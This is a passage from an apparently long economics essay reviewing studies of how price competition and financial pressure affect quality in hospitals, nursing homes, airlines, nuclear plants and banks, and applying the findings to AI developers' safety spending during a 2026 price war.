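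The two opposite results may be less reliable than they look. The measure of market power also rises with the number of patients living nearby, so it does not capture competition alone. Hospitals that scored high for one group of patients usually scored high for the other, which makes the two effects hard to separate. An error that pushes one estimate up therefore tends to push the other down. The estimate of the combined effect is probably more reliable. In a simulated rise in market power over both groups at once, heart-attack deaths barely changed.

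Gaynor and Town review other American studies from markets where hospitals negotiated prices, and several find a benefit from competition. Sohn and Rathouz studied angioplasty, a procedure to open blocked arteries, at 116 Californian hospitals in 1995 and found fewer deaths where hospitals faced more competition. Escarce and colleagues studied six conditions and found lower death rates in competitive markets in California and New York, but not in Wisconsin. Rogowski and colleagues also studied six conditions in California and found lower death rates in competitive markets for three to five of them, depending on how they measured competition. They found no significant effect for heart attacks.

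One Californian study had similar findings to the English ones. Mukamel and colleagues studied 1982 to 1989, when private insurers began contracting only with selected hospitals. They expected hospitals to move money from clinical care, which patients find hard to judge, to comforts that patients notice. They concluded that competition reduced clinical spending and so raised death rates.

Quality mostly does not improve when rival hospitals merge, although it should if price competition damages quality. Ho and Hamilton found no detectable change in heart-attack or stroke deaths after 130 American hospital mergers, and Mutter and colleagues found no effect on most measures of quality after 42 mergers in 16 states. This is only weak evidence against premise 1, because hospitals often merge for reasons that also affect quality, such as financial trouble.

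The Netherlands also lets hospitals negotiate prices with health insurers. In an overview of competition in health care, the OECD accepts the English evidence of harm but reports that Dutch results show no adverse effect of price competition on quality. However, Dutch competition may have been fairly mild. According to Gaynor and Town, half of Dutch hospitals in 2010 faced no more competition than they would in a market of three equal hospitals.

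### When premise 1 holds

The evidence does not support premise 1 as a general rule. American hospitals often competed on price without measurable harm to patients, and sometimes with a benefit. The English studies are good evidence that price competition can harm patients, and the conditions in England help explain why. Buyers had tight budgets and could compare prices, but they had no published death rates, and patients could not easily switch to a different buyer.

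In Los Angeles, quality could affect a hospital's income in more ways. HMOs may have considered quality when choosing hospitals for their networks, and patients could consider it when choosing an insurer. Gowrisankaran and Town cite evidence that HMO members were more likely to have bypass surgery at better hospitals. This may explain the difference from England, but no study has tested it by measuring how competition changed price and quality elasticities in both places.

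Direct estimates suggest that quality elasticity can be low even when the outcome is serious and measurable. In a study of American kidney transplants that Gaynor and Town discuss, Howard compared each centre's transplant failure rate with the rate expected for its patients. A centre with a 10% worse result lost only about 1.2% of its patients, or 2.2% of those with private insurance. The true response may be stronger, because Howard did not account for price differences and the better centres may have been more expensive.

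For AI, premise 1 is therefore most plausible when a company with a tight budget buys access to a model, can compare prices but not safety, and passes the risk to people who have no say in the purchase. It is much less plausible when the buyer suffers from failures and can trace them to the model.

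## Hospitals that compete at a fixed price

When the state sets the price, hospitals cannot compete by lowering it, so theory predicts that competition raises quality as long as hospitals earn something on each extra patient. Most of the evidence on heart attacks supports this prediction, but the evidence on planned surgery often does not, possibly because of the price itself.

### Medicare patients and the problem of measuring competition

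Kessler and McClellan (1999), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, studied nearly all Medicare patients outside rural areas who were hospitalized with a new heart attack in 1985, 1988, 1991 or 1994. Much of their work went into keeping hospital quality from distorting their measure of competition.

Earlier researchers often drew a circle around each hospital, wide enough to include about 75% of its patients, and counted the other hospitals inside it as rivals. Kessler and McClellan explain that this is misleading because a hospital's quality affects the size of its circle. An excellent hospital attracts patients from far away, so its circle is large and seems to contain many competitors, while a bad hospital attracts only people who live nearby and looks like a monopoly. A researcher would then find that competition is correlated with higher quality even if competition had no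 effect on quality.

Kessler and McClellan replaced actual patient flows with predicted ones, in three steps:

1. They estimated how patients choose a hospital, using mainly how much further away it is than the nearest alternatives. They also used its size, ownership and teaching status, and the patient's age, sex and race.
2. They gave each patient a probability of going to each hospital within 35 miles, or 100 miles for large teaching hospitals. Adding these up gave each hospital's predicted share of the patients in every zip code.
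3. They calculated the HHI from the predicted shares and assigned it to patients according to where they lived, whichever hospital they actually used.

Suppose the model predicts that 60% of the patients in a zip code will go to hospital A and 40% to hospital B. The predicted HHI is 3,600 + 1,600 = 5,200. If 90% go to A because it is better, an index based on actual flows would be 8,200, and A's quality would look like a lack of competition. The full method also averages over all the zip codes a hospital serves, because a hospital probably sets one standard of care for all its patients.

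The study then compared each zip code with itself over time, as nearby hospitals opened, closed or merged, so lasting differences between places, such as poverty, could not have produced the result.

In the 1980s, competition made treatment more expensive and may have saved some lives. From 1991, it lowered both costs and deaths. Patients in the least competitive quarter of areas were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than patients in the most competitive quarter, and their hospital care cost about 8% more. The difference in deaths equals 4.4% of the average death rate in 1994. The finding on costs depends on how competition is measured. When Kessler and McClellan repeated the analysis with the older circle method, competition still seemed to raise costs after 1990.

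This is an imperfect test of competition at fixed prices. Medicare paid more for heart-attack patients who had bypass surgery, so hospitals could raise their income by treating patients more intensively. Hospitals also negotiated prices with HMOs. In states with many HMO members, competition was clearly associated with fewer deaths among Medicare patients. In the other states, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from competition for privately insured patients, where price did matter, which would count against premise 1.

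Other American studies mostly had similar findings. Gaynor and colleagues cite work by Kessler and Geppert in which high-risk Medicare patients died more often in highly concentrated markets, while low-risk patients did equally well regardless of concentration. But they also cite Mukamel and colleagues, who found that competition had no effect on Medicare deaths from all causes, and the Los Angeles study, which found that it harmed Medicare patients.

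### What England changed in 2006

The English reform is a clearer test because the government changed the rules for the whole country within a short time. Family doctors had to offer patients a choice of five hospitals, but only for planned care. A new booking system showed each hospital's distance and waiting times, and from 2007 a public website added death rates and infection rates. Hospitals now earned over 60% of their income from care paid for at fixed prices, which the government had been phasing in since 2003.

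Although the hospitals were public, they had reasons to care about losing patients. The government could replace the managers of a hospital that performed badly, and it let the best performers keep their surpluses.

Patients did respond to quality, though just 45% in a government survey recalled being offered a choice of hospital. Gaynor and colleagues found that hospitals with the lowest heart-attack death rates in 2003 gained more planned patients by 2007 than those with the highest rates. In the Dorfman-Steiner model, this means the quality elasticity was above zero.

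### The before-and-after comparison

English heart-attack deaths were already falling before the reform, largely because of better treatment, so comparing 2005 with 2008 would not isolate the reform's effect. Both main studies instead use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the death rate falls from 15% to 13% in a city with many hospitals and from 15% to 14% in a town with one. Better treatment in both places can explain the drop of one percentage point that they share. The method attributes the city's additional one-point drop to competition. This is valid only if death rates in the two places would otherwise have fallen at the same pace.

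Cooper and colleagues applied the method to about 430,000 heart-attack patients treated between 2002 and 2008. Before the reform, death rates adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and income fell at almost the same pace in competitive and uncompetitive areas. Afterwards, they fell faster in the competitive ones. Moving from two equal-sized hospitals to four was associated with an extra fall in the death rate of 0.39 percentage points a year. The researchers estimate that the reform prevented about 300 heart-attack deaths a year in England.

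Cities have more hospitals than the countryside, so something else about cities might explain this result. To check, Cooper and colleagues replaced competition between hospitals with competition between local secondary schools, which is also stronger in cities but should not affect heart attacks. With the school measure, the effect disappeared. Their year-by-year estimates are less decisive, because the difference is statistically significant for 2007 but not for 2006 or 2008.

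Gaynor and colleagues compared 2003 with 2007 and used predicted patient flows, as Kessler and McClellan had. In an early version of their study, a 10% lower HHI went with 2.46% fewer deaths among heart-attack patients, a drop of about a third of a percentage point from an average death rate of 13.2%. Deaths from all causes fell by about 0.7%. Patients went home slightly sooner, and spending did not rise. The result held when the researchers counted deaths outside hospital, so hospitals were not improving their figures by sending dying patients home.

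The size of the heart-attack effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate fell by about 45% when the researchers included small hospitals and gave more weight to hospitals with more patients. Without adjustments for patients and staffing, the estimate for deaths in hospital was less than half as large and not statistically significant, but the estimate that also counted deaths elsewhere remained significant.

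One of their checks helps separate the two channels. The new national price was an average, so low-cost hospitals received a windfall and high-cost hospitals took a loss. If money explained the results, adjusting for each hospital's surplus or deficit should have weakened them, but it changed them very little. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the incentive to attract patients.

In the version published in 2013, heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, and the lives saved were valued at $479 million a year, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). That is well under 1% of the health service's budget of about £100 billion. The benefit was small partly because the reform lowered the average HHI, a measure of market concentration,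 by only 118 points. A fall of that size corresponds to 0.2% fewer hospital deaths in the early version's estimates.

### Could choosing a hip surgeon save heart-attack patients?

The new choice did not extend to heart-attack patients, so critics doubted that the reform could have caused the fall in deaths.

The usual reply, that competition improves the whole hospital, is more convincing if someone can show how. Cooper and colleagues suggest clinical audits, new technology and better management as possible steps. In an earlier version, they add that English hospitals had room to improve because they differed widely in how quickly they gave heart-attack patients clot-dissolving drugs and in whether they offered angioplasty. They could not tell from their data whether hospitals made these improvements.

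The best evidence for this mechanism is a 2015 study of hospital management by Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper, Stephan Seiler and John Van Reenen. They asked hospital staff about practices such as how managers promoted nurses and how patients moved through the building, and scored each hospital's management on the answers. Hospitals with more rivals scored higher. Cooper and colleagues, citing an early version of the study, report that a hospital whose score was one standard deviation higher had a heart-attack death rate 0.66 percentage points lower.

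Good management might itself affect how many hospitals an area has, for instance if well-run hospitals drive others to close. To address this, Bloom and his co-authors used the fact that governments avoid closing hospitals in areas where an election could go either way, because closures are unpopular. These areas keep more hospitals for reasons unrelated to management quality, and management was better there too. But the study compares hospitals at one point in time, so it makes the mechanism plausible without showing that management improved after 2006 because of the reform.

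Two other findings support a general improvement. Gaynor and colleagues found nearly the same result for deaths from all causes when they excluded heart attacks. Cooper and colleagues report that English hospitals with high heart-attack death rates also tended to have high overall death rates, though the correlation was only 0.33, about as weak as those between conditions in American hospitals.

A critic writing for the Health Foundation, a British charity, raised a different objection. Both studies depend on routine administrative records identifying heart attacks correctly and on statistical adjustment removing differences in how ill patients were. The critic considered these assumptions dubious and concluded that competition had at best a marginal benefit. Such errors would create a false effect only if they changed differently in competitive areas after 2006. Gaynor and colleagues added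 another measure of how ill patients were, and their estimates hardly moved. This partly answers the objection, but the added measure comes from the same records.

Later research casts more doubt on the heart-attack result. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe* (Timofeyev, Goldenova and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Moscelli, Gravelle, Siciliani and Santos that extended the English data to 2010 and distinguished between types of heart attack and stroke, which carry very different risks. After the reform, competition slightly reduced deaths from hip fractures, but the reductions for heart attacks and strokes were too small to distinguish from chance.

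### When the fixed price is too low

Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani also studied planned operations between 2002 and 2011. Hospitals did compete for these patients, so if competition at fixed prices raises quality, the improvement should be clearest here. Yet after the reform, hip and knee patients at public hospitals facing more competition waited longer and were more likely to need emergency readmission. The researchers detected no change for heart bypass surgery. Timofeyev and colleagues also cite Skellern, who measured how much better patients said they felt after hip and knee replacements and found that the reform reduced these gains.

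Moscelli and his co-authors attribute the pattern to prices. Hospitals lost more under the national tariff on hip and knee replacements than on bypass surgery. A hospital that loses money on each patient can save money by letting its service get worse, because some patients then go to a nearby hospital instead. A hospital with no others nearby cannot shed patients as easily, so competition itself creates the incentive to let service get worse.

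Evidence from other countries fits this account. Shen, cited by Cooper and colleagues, found that lower Medicare payments led to more deaths, particularly in competitive markets. When Norway let patients choose their hospital in 2001, heart-attack deaths fell more in competitive regions, although this result depended on how researchers measured competition. Timofeyev and colleagues report that competition had stronger effects for treatments with higher prices.

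Hospitals may also have shifted effort between departments. If patients judge a hospital by its emergency death rates, managers have a reason to improve emergency care at the expense of hip surgery. This is the multitasking problem again, though here emergency patients gain. The English reform may still have done more good than harm, since preventing a death matters more than preventing a readmission, and patients could now switch to a better surgeon.

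Any seller, including an AI developer, that charges less than it costs to serve a customer loses money by attracting more customers, unless those customers become profitable later.

### Results across Europe

Timofeyev and colleagues reviewed 14 European studies published between 2015 and April 2024. Eight found that competition was associated with better care, one found harm, three found no association and two had mixed results.

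This count overstates how well the studies support competition at fixed prices. Some come from the Netherlands, where hospitals negotiate prices. One favourable result comes from the closure of Swedish emergency hospitals. Heart-attack patients who then lived further from a hospital were less likely to survive, but that is an effect of distance and would occur even if hospitals never competed. One of the closer tests is a reform of hip replacement in Stockholm that introduced competition and a single payment for the operation and its complications. It made no detectable difference to how patients felt one or six years later.

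The results also vary by condition. In Norway, competition was associated with fewer deaths overall, no change in stroke deaths, and more readmissions. In France, patients were less likely to die after bowel-cancer surgery where hospitals had more competitors. French breast-cancer patients were more likely to receive newer procedures in competitive markets, but hospitals that treated few patients provided worse care, so having too many small hospitals in a market was also a problem.

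### One country under two regimes

England tried competition under both price rules, which makes it possible to compare them within one health service.

| | Internal market, 1990s | Patient choice, from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Hospitals and buyers negotiated it | The state set it for each treatment |
| Who chose the hospital | Health authorities and fundholding doctors | Patients, with their family doctor |
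| Public information on quality | No death rates until 1999 | Waiting times, then death and infection rates |
| Surpluses | Hospitals could not keep them | The best performers could keep them |
| Heart-attack deaths where hospitals had more rivals | Higher | Fell faster in the main studies |

Having many rivals nearby was associated with worse care under one set of rules and better care under another, which is evidence against any general claim that competition erodes quality. But the government changed several rules at once, so the comparison does not show that fixing the price made the difference. Patients who could see death rates and choose their hospital might have rewarded good hospitals even if prices had remained negotiable.

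The family doctor's new role may have mattered as well. A patient usually has a hip replaced once, but a doctor refers many such patients and learns which hospitals do the operation well. Cooper and colleagues point out that this gives hospitals something like the repeat customers that Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation requires. Fundholding doctors in the 1990s had the same knowledge, but they also had a budget to protect.

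Health spending also rose sharply in the years around the second reform. The increase reached the whole country, so it cannot easily explain why competitive areas improved faster, but it may have helped hospitals respond to rivals by improving care.

The contrast may also be smaller than it looks, because poverty or illness in cities may account for some of the extra deaths in the 1990s studies. Gaynor and colleagues plot death rates against market concentration for 2003 and find more deaths in areas with many hospitals, even though the government had by then discouraged competition for six years. The 1990s study that followed hospitals through changes in policy is less likely to have this problem.

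England never combined strong price competition with published death rates, so its history is not enough to separate the effect of prices from that of information. Two studies in Timofeyev and colleagues' review suggest that information matters apart from prices. When Germany first published hospitals' performance data in 2008, care for stroke patients improved more where competition was stronger. In the Italian region of Lombardy, where only hospital managers could see the quality rankings, one study found no link between competition and deaths or readmissions. But another study found that Lombardy's hospitals responded to each other's quality, perhaps because managers compared their rankings.

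AI developers set their own prices, so the gains in England after 2006 are not a basis for predicting how competition will affect them. But if information produced much of those gains, developers could benefit from competition without fixed prices, though they would still need customers who can compare the safety of their models and have a reason to care about it.

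## What happens to safety when money runs short

A new rival changes both how much cash a firm has and how much each customer is worth to it, so local competition is a poor test of premise 2. Events outside the local market, such as a change in what the government pays or a stock market crash, are better tests.

When a firm's investments lose value, it has less money to spend but earns the same profit from each customer, so any effect on safety comes through the budget alone. A cut in the price the firm receives also lowers its profit per customer, so both the smaller budget and the lower profit per customer can affect safety.

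### Cuts in what Medicare pays

Shen (2003), in *The effect of financial pressure on the quality of care in hospitals*, studied two sources of pressure on American hospitals: changes in Medicare's payment formulas and the spread of HMOs, which bargain for lower prices. The data cover general hospitals across the continental United States from 1985 to 1994 and are described in Shen's thesis, *The Effect of Market Reforms and Ownership Choice*. Both led to more deaths soon after a heart attack, but neither affected survival beyond a year. Worse care may have mainly hastened the deaths of patients who were too frail to live much longer.

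Evidence of longer-lasting harm comes from the Balanced Budget Act of 1997, which cut Medicare's payments for hospital stays by about 5% between 1998 and 2000 (*How Medicare's hospital payment cuts are costly*, from the health policy blog The Incidental Economist). *The Long-Term Impact of Medicare Payment Reductions on Patient Outcomes* (Wu and Shen, 2011) followed Medicare heart-attack patients at about 1,400 urban hospitals from 1995 to 2005.

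A hospital's actual loss of revenue is a misleading measure of the cut, because the hospital can recover some revenue by recording its patients as sicker than before. Wu and Shen therefore calculated how much the new formulas would have reduced each hospital's prices if its mix of patients had stayed the same as in 1996. They combined this with the hospital's dependence on Medicare to predict its loss. The quarter of hospitals with the largest predicted losses lost an average of $616 per patient, while the quarter at the other end gained $260.

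Until 2000, death rates followed similar trends at hospitals with large and small cuts. Between 2001 and 2005, death rates at hospitals with large cuts rose by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points relative to those with small cuts, depending on whether the researchers counted deaths within a week, a month, three months or a year. Much of this gap arose because deaths within a month kept falling at hospitals with small cuts but levelled off at those with large cuts. Deaths inside the hospital showed no difference, perhaps partly because hospitals with large cuts sent patients home about a quarter of a day sooner.

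Spending changed years before death rates did. Relative to the comparison group, hospitals with large cuts employed about 16 fewer registered nurses by 2000 and spent $15,305 less per bed. In 2001–05 the spending gap widened to $67,701 per bed. Wu and Shen suggest that hospitals still had some slack in the late 1990s, so the first cuts did little damage. Earlier studies, which followed patients only until 2001, had found little or no effect on deaths.

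*Reductions in Medicare Payments and Patient Outcomes* (Shen and Wu, 2013) later examined the same cuts for five conditions. For four of them, including stroke and pneumonia, one-year death rates fell by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points less at hospitals with large cuts. For hip fractures, the difference was not statistically significant.

The hospitals with large cuts were already more often teaching hospitals and faced more competition than those with small cuts. They later treated fewer heart-attack patients, and those patients were slightly older. Wu and Shen judge these differences too small to explain the gap in deaths, but they cannot rule out that hospitals with small cuts improved after 2001 for some other reason. The effect is also modest. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes an elasticity of 0.2 from the published version of the study, so a 10% loss of Medicare revenue would go with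 about 2% more deaths.

Wu and Shen attribute the deaths to a shortage of resources, which is the budget channel. Their evidence does not exclude the incentive channel, because lower payments per Medicare patient would have given even a hospital with plenty of cash less reason to attract those patients. Hospitals with large cuts shifted towards privately insured patients, and Medicare's share of their patients fell by 4 to 5 percentage points.

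Competition may also have made the cuts more damaging. A hospital that loses public money can try to charge private insurers more, but Wu and Shen cite an estimate that hospitals recovered only 21% of the cuts this way. They think hospitals could have passed on more in the early 1980s, when price competition was weaker.

### A loss that leaves prices unchanged

The 2008 stock market crash is a cleaner test of the budget channel. American nonprofit hospitals held $244 billion in net assets in 2007, and investment income covered part of their running costs. *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?* (Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody, 2017) compares hospitals that lost a lot in the crash with hospitals that lost little. Among hospitals outside larger groups, a quarter lost at least 7.9% on their investments that year, while another quarter gained at least 0.5%. The losses were unrelated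 to local unemployment, so they probably reflect how each hospital had invested rather than its patients' finances.

The average hospital closed some services that lose money, but it did not reduce its spending per patient, treat fewer people who could not pay, or raise its prices. The study tracked trauma care, emergency psychiatric care, and drug and alcohol treatment. Before the crash, the average hospital offered a little over a third of these three services, and a hospital with an average loss reduced that share by two percentage points. The study found no comparable fall in three profitable services, including heart surgery.

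This is limited support for premise 2. Spending per patient is a crude measure of quality, and the researchers tested several outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. The result for unprofitable services holds after correcting for the number of outcomes, but a joint test of all the outcomes is not statistically significant.

Nationally ranked hospitals and the main teaching hospitals of medical schools, which have a strong position in their markets, seem to have raised prices after large losses, although the estimate is imprecise. They make up less than a tenth of hospitals. The others probably could not raise prices, so they had to absorb the loss or cut something.

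Dranove and colleagues point out that a price cut could do more damage than a crash, because only the price cut changes the most profitable amount to spend on each patient. This may be why Wu and Shen found fewer nurses after the Medicare cuts, while ordinary care changed little after the crash.

The reasoning assumes that the hospital can still borrow. *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress?* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when hospitals' ability to borrow fell, as it did for many in the financial crisis. Deaths rose more at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofit ones, where there was no significant increase. The additional deaths were concentrated among vulnerable patients, such as those with public insurance or high-risk diagnoses. A profit-seeking firm that depends on lenders can therefore cut quality for lack of cash, even when spending on it would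 have paid off later.

### Whether extra money buys quality

If a shortage of money harms quality, more money might improve it. Martin Hackmann's 2019 study of nursing homes in Pennsylvania compares paying homes more with giving them more competitors as ways to raise quality. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for most residents' care at rates the state sets. Pennsylvania based each home's rate partly on the costs of similar homes elsewhere, so the rate could change for reasons unrelated to the home's own market. Hackmann used these changes to estimate an economic model of the industry.

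In the model, a 10% increase in Medicaid rates leads nursing homes to employ 8.7% more skilled nurses per resident. Adding competitors increases staffing only slightly, probably because homes make little profit on each Medicaid resident. Suppose the state pays $100 a day for a resident who costs $90. A 10% increase in the rate doubles the profit from $10 to $20, so attracting a resident through better care is worth twice as much. A new competitor might make families more responsive to quality, but the home would still earn only $10 a day on each resident. The result concerns staffing, so the study does not show directly that residents were healthier.

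In Hackmann's model, nursing homes receive the extra money per resident, which gives them a reason to compete for residents. A lump-sum grant of the same total would make them richer without giving them that reason. His result therefore supports the incentive channel more than the budget channel.

High prices do not buy quality everywhere. Cooper, Doyle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Higher-Priced Hospitals Deliver Higher-Quality Care?*, studied 191,045 emergency admissions of privately insured Americans between 2008 and 2014. Expensive hospitals tend to receive sicker patients, so simply comparing death rates would be unfair to them. The researchers instead compared patients picked up by different ambulance companies. Which company answers a call is close to chance, and each company tends to favour particular hospitals, so neighbours with similar emergencies end up at hospitals with different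 prices.

Ambulance patients taken to an expensive hospital were 1.02 percentage points less likely to die there than those taken to a hospital whose price was $9,396 lower, roughly the gap between the 20th and 80th percentiles. The average death rate was 2.75%. Nearly all of the benefit came from hospitals in markets with an HHI below 4,000 (the equivalent of two and a half equal-sized hospitals), where the reduction was 1.29 points. In more concentrated markets, expensive hospitals added about as much to the cost of care, but there was no detectable reduction in deaths.

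Bargaining may explain this. When insurers have alternatives, they will pay more only for a hospital that patients want, so a high price rewards quality, but a hospital without nearby competitors can charge a high price because insurers have no other choice. The study compares existing hospitals and does not test what a hospital would do if its price rose. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a firm with wide margins will spend them on safety, and it shows that a better hospital can still charge more when hospitals compete on price.

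### Airline profits and accidents

Poor quality in hospitals and nursing homes harms the people receiving care. An airline crash can also kill people on the ground, although most victims are passengers. Nancy Rose's 1990 study covered 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, a period that includes the 1978 deregulation of fares and routes. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, so that the cost of a crash could not explain a low margin.

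Less profitable airlines had more accidents and near-accidents. The relationship was strongest among smaller carriers and hard to detect among the largest. This fits the budget channel, which predicts that firms with the weakest finances will be the first to cut safety spending, since small airlines usually find it harder to borrow through a bad year. But poor management could cause both low profits and accidents, and large airlines may protect their safety records because they have more future business to lose.

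The airline industry's overall accident rate kept falling after deregulation, even though airlines competed much harder on fares. Better aircraft and navigation helped every airline, and the federal safety regulator still set rules for maintenance and crew training. Rose's finding is compatible with this because it concerns differences between airlines.

### Why nuclear plants did not become less safe

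Nuclear power is a closer parallel to the most serious AI risks, because a bad accident would mostly harm people who never chose the plant as a supplier. American utilities used to sell electricity at regulated prices that covered their costs. From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that had to cover their costs by selling power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut safety spending.

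Catherine Hausman's 2014 study tracked reactors before and after these sales and compared them with reactors that utilities kept. Its safety measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Safety did not deteriorate on any measure and improved on some. The sold reactors also produced more electricity.

The main reason is probably that an outage costs revenue. A reactor's fuel is cheap and most of its other costs continue while it stands idle, so its owner loses nearly the full value of the electricity. For a reactor of 1,000 megawatts and a price of $40 per megawatt-hour, the loss per day is:

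1,000 × 24 × $40 = $960,000

Competition gave independent plant owners a stronger reason to prevent breakdowns, because they could not recover their costs from customers when a plant ran poorly, as regulated utilities often could. Much of what prevents breakdowns, such as good maintenance and well-trained operators, also prevents accidents.

The second reason is that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every plant. They can see work that customers can't, and the commission can order a reactor to shut down, so neglect that an inspector discovers can cost the owner the same $960,000 a day. Fear of lawsuits alone would be too weak a deterrent, because American law limits what operators must pay after an accident.

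The same arithmetic can also discourage precautions that require an outage. In 2001 the commission wanted several reactors inspected for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, persuaded it to let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission had an inspector on site, but its inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

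Meltdowns are too rare to study directly, so Hausman's study had to rely on lesser events that may not predict them. An owner could reduce everyday failures, which cost it money, and still neglect precautions against a disaster that will probably never happen while it owns the plant.

The comparison suggests that competition will protect the kinds of safety that keep an AI developer's service running. Developers lose business when a model crashes or deletes customers' files, but they keep earning money from a model that gives useful help to an attacker unless someone detects the problem and forces them to withdraw the model.

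### Banks with less to lose

Banks show how competition can endanger outsiders even when a firm is not short of cash. If the law limits competition, a bank can expect good profits for years, which makes its licence, or charter, valuable. A bank that fails loses those profits. In the United States, deposit insurance repays most depositors, so the losses from a failure fall largely on the insurer and possibly on taxpayers.

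Suppose a risky set of loans has an even chance of earning a bank's owners an extra $20 million or bankrupting the bank. Assume for simplicity that the owners have none of their own money in the bank, so they would lose only its future profits if it failed. If those profits are worth $50 million, the average gain from the gamble is $10 million and the average loss is $25 million, so the owners refuse it. If competition has reduced future profits to $10 million, the average loss is only $5 million and the gamble becomes attractive.

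Michael Keeley tested this idea in a 1990 study of large American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, when new competitors and looser rules were reducing the value of bank charters. He measured that value by comparing each bank's market value with its book value. Banks with more valuable charters held more capital against losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that these depositors considered them safer.

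A well-run bank might be both valuable and safe for reasons unrelated to competition. Economists also still dispute whether competition makes banks riskier in general. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued in 2005 that it can make banks safer by lowering the interest rates borrowers pay, which makes them less likely to default.

In Keeley's mechanism, as in Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation, a firm behaves well to protect its future profits. Keeley's mechanism requires only that a disaster would end the business, even if customers never notice how the firm behaves. Price competition could therefore weaken an AI developer's reasons for preventing a catastrophe even if its customers don't care about outsiders and investors supply all the cash it wants. Expected future profits matter more than today's margin, so a developer that is losing money may still be careful if its owners expect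 it to become very profitable. The mechanism no longer applies if the developer expects to survive the disaster, for example because nobody could trace the harm to its model.

### What firms cut first

When money runs short, firms tend to cut spending they can postpone first. *Investment Decisions of Nonprofit Firms* finds that nonprofit hospitals change their spending on buildings and equipment by 10 to 28 cents for every dollar they receive from financial assets, while salaries and executive pay hardly change. The effect on building and equipment spending is larger at hospitals that seem to have trouble raising money. At an AI developer, the closest equivalent to postponed equipment may be computing power for safety experiments, which managers can move to other work without dismissing anyone.

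Services for people who bring in little revenue are also at risk, such as the trauma and addiction services that hospitals closed after 2008 and probably the care of New Jersey's uninsured heart-attack patients. Research on safety for outsiders is similar because a developer pays for it out of what it earns elsewhere. Ordinary care suffered when Medicare lowered the payment for each patient and hospitals could not pass the loss on. Those payment cuts are also closer to what a price war does to a developer.

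The evidence supports premise 2 for firms that have trouble borrowing or raising prices, but it does not support the claim that wider margins would restore safety. Unlike a monopoly hospital, Pennsylvania's nursing homes had a reason to spend higher rates on nurses, because better care attracted residents who brought the higher rate with them. When safety doesn't attract customers, extra money helps only if the people in charge want to spend it on safety or an inspector can make neglect expensive.

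## Are AI developers' margins being compressed

Prices for AI models fell sharply in 2026, but developers' margins did not necessarily shrink, because the cost of running models is also falling. Testing premise 3 therefore requires evidence from developers' financial accounts, and some of it became public in October 2026.

### Prices, capability and margin

Developers charge mainly by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Reports of falling prices usually refer to what customers pay for work of a given standard. That price drops quickly because each generation of cheap models matches the previous generation's expensive ones. The price of the best model doesn't have to drop, since a developer can charge as much for a new flagship as it did for the old one.

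Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile from an investment-research firm, lists Fable 5.1 at $50 per million output tokens and Opus 5.5 at $20. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said Opus 5.5, released in September, was at the level of Fable 5.1. If that is right, the output price of this level of capability fell by 60%, although Fable 5.1 itself still cost $50.

The margin also depends on what it costs to serve customers. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 on the computing power to produce them. If the price then falls tenfold, to $1, the developer keeps its 60% margin only if its computing costs also fall tenfold, and it loses $3 per million tokens if they stay the same.

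| | Price | Cost of serving | Kept | Gross margin | Usage needed for the same gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 | $4 | $6 | 60% | 1× |
| Cost also falls tenfold | $1 | $0.40 | $0.60 | 60% | 10× |
| Cost falls only fivefold | $1 | $0.80 | $0.20 | 20% | 30× |

If the price and the cost per token both fall tenfold, the gross margin does not change, but the developer needs ten times the usage to earn the same gross profit, which pays for research, staff and safety testing. Such growth is possible, because an agent that works on a task for hours uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers a question. A customer whose usage rises tenfold brings in the same gross profit as before, so the developer has the same incentive to win that customer through quality.

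### The price war of 2026

The pressure came partly from customers. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies as having "sticker shock" over their AI bills. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

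Chinese developers offered these companies a cheaper alternative. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own or rented computers. Liu reports in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (2026) that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, cost $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for Anthropic's Sonnet 5. An entrepreneur in Los Angeles told Liu that GLM-5.2 matched Claude on about 70% of his daily work.

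By 3 August, Martindale (2026) was writing about "crashing token prices" in *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. On 30 August, Liu reported that OpenAI was cutting prices by 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and that Anthropic had abandoned a planned price rise for Sonnet 5.

In September, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released V4.1 Flash, a cheap model that it said beat its previous flagship on several tests. On 21 September, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.7 and promoted it as good value. The next day, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40% less to run than July's Opus 5. Within hours, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half the promotional price it was then charging for GPT-5.6. Mills (2026) notes in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that new models wiped out much of Grok's price advantage in only 24 hours.

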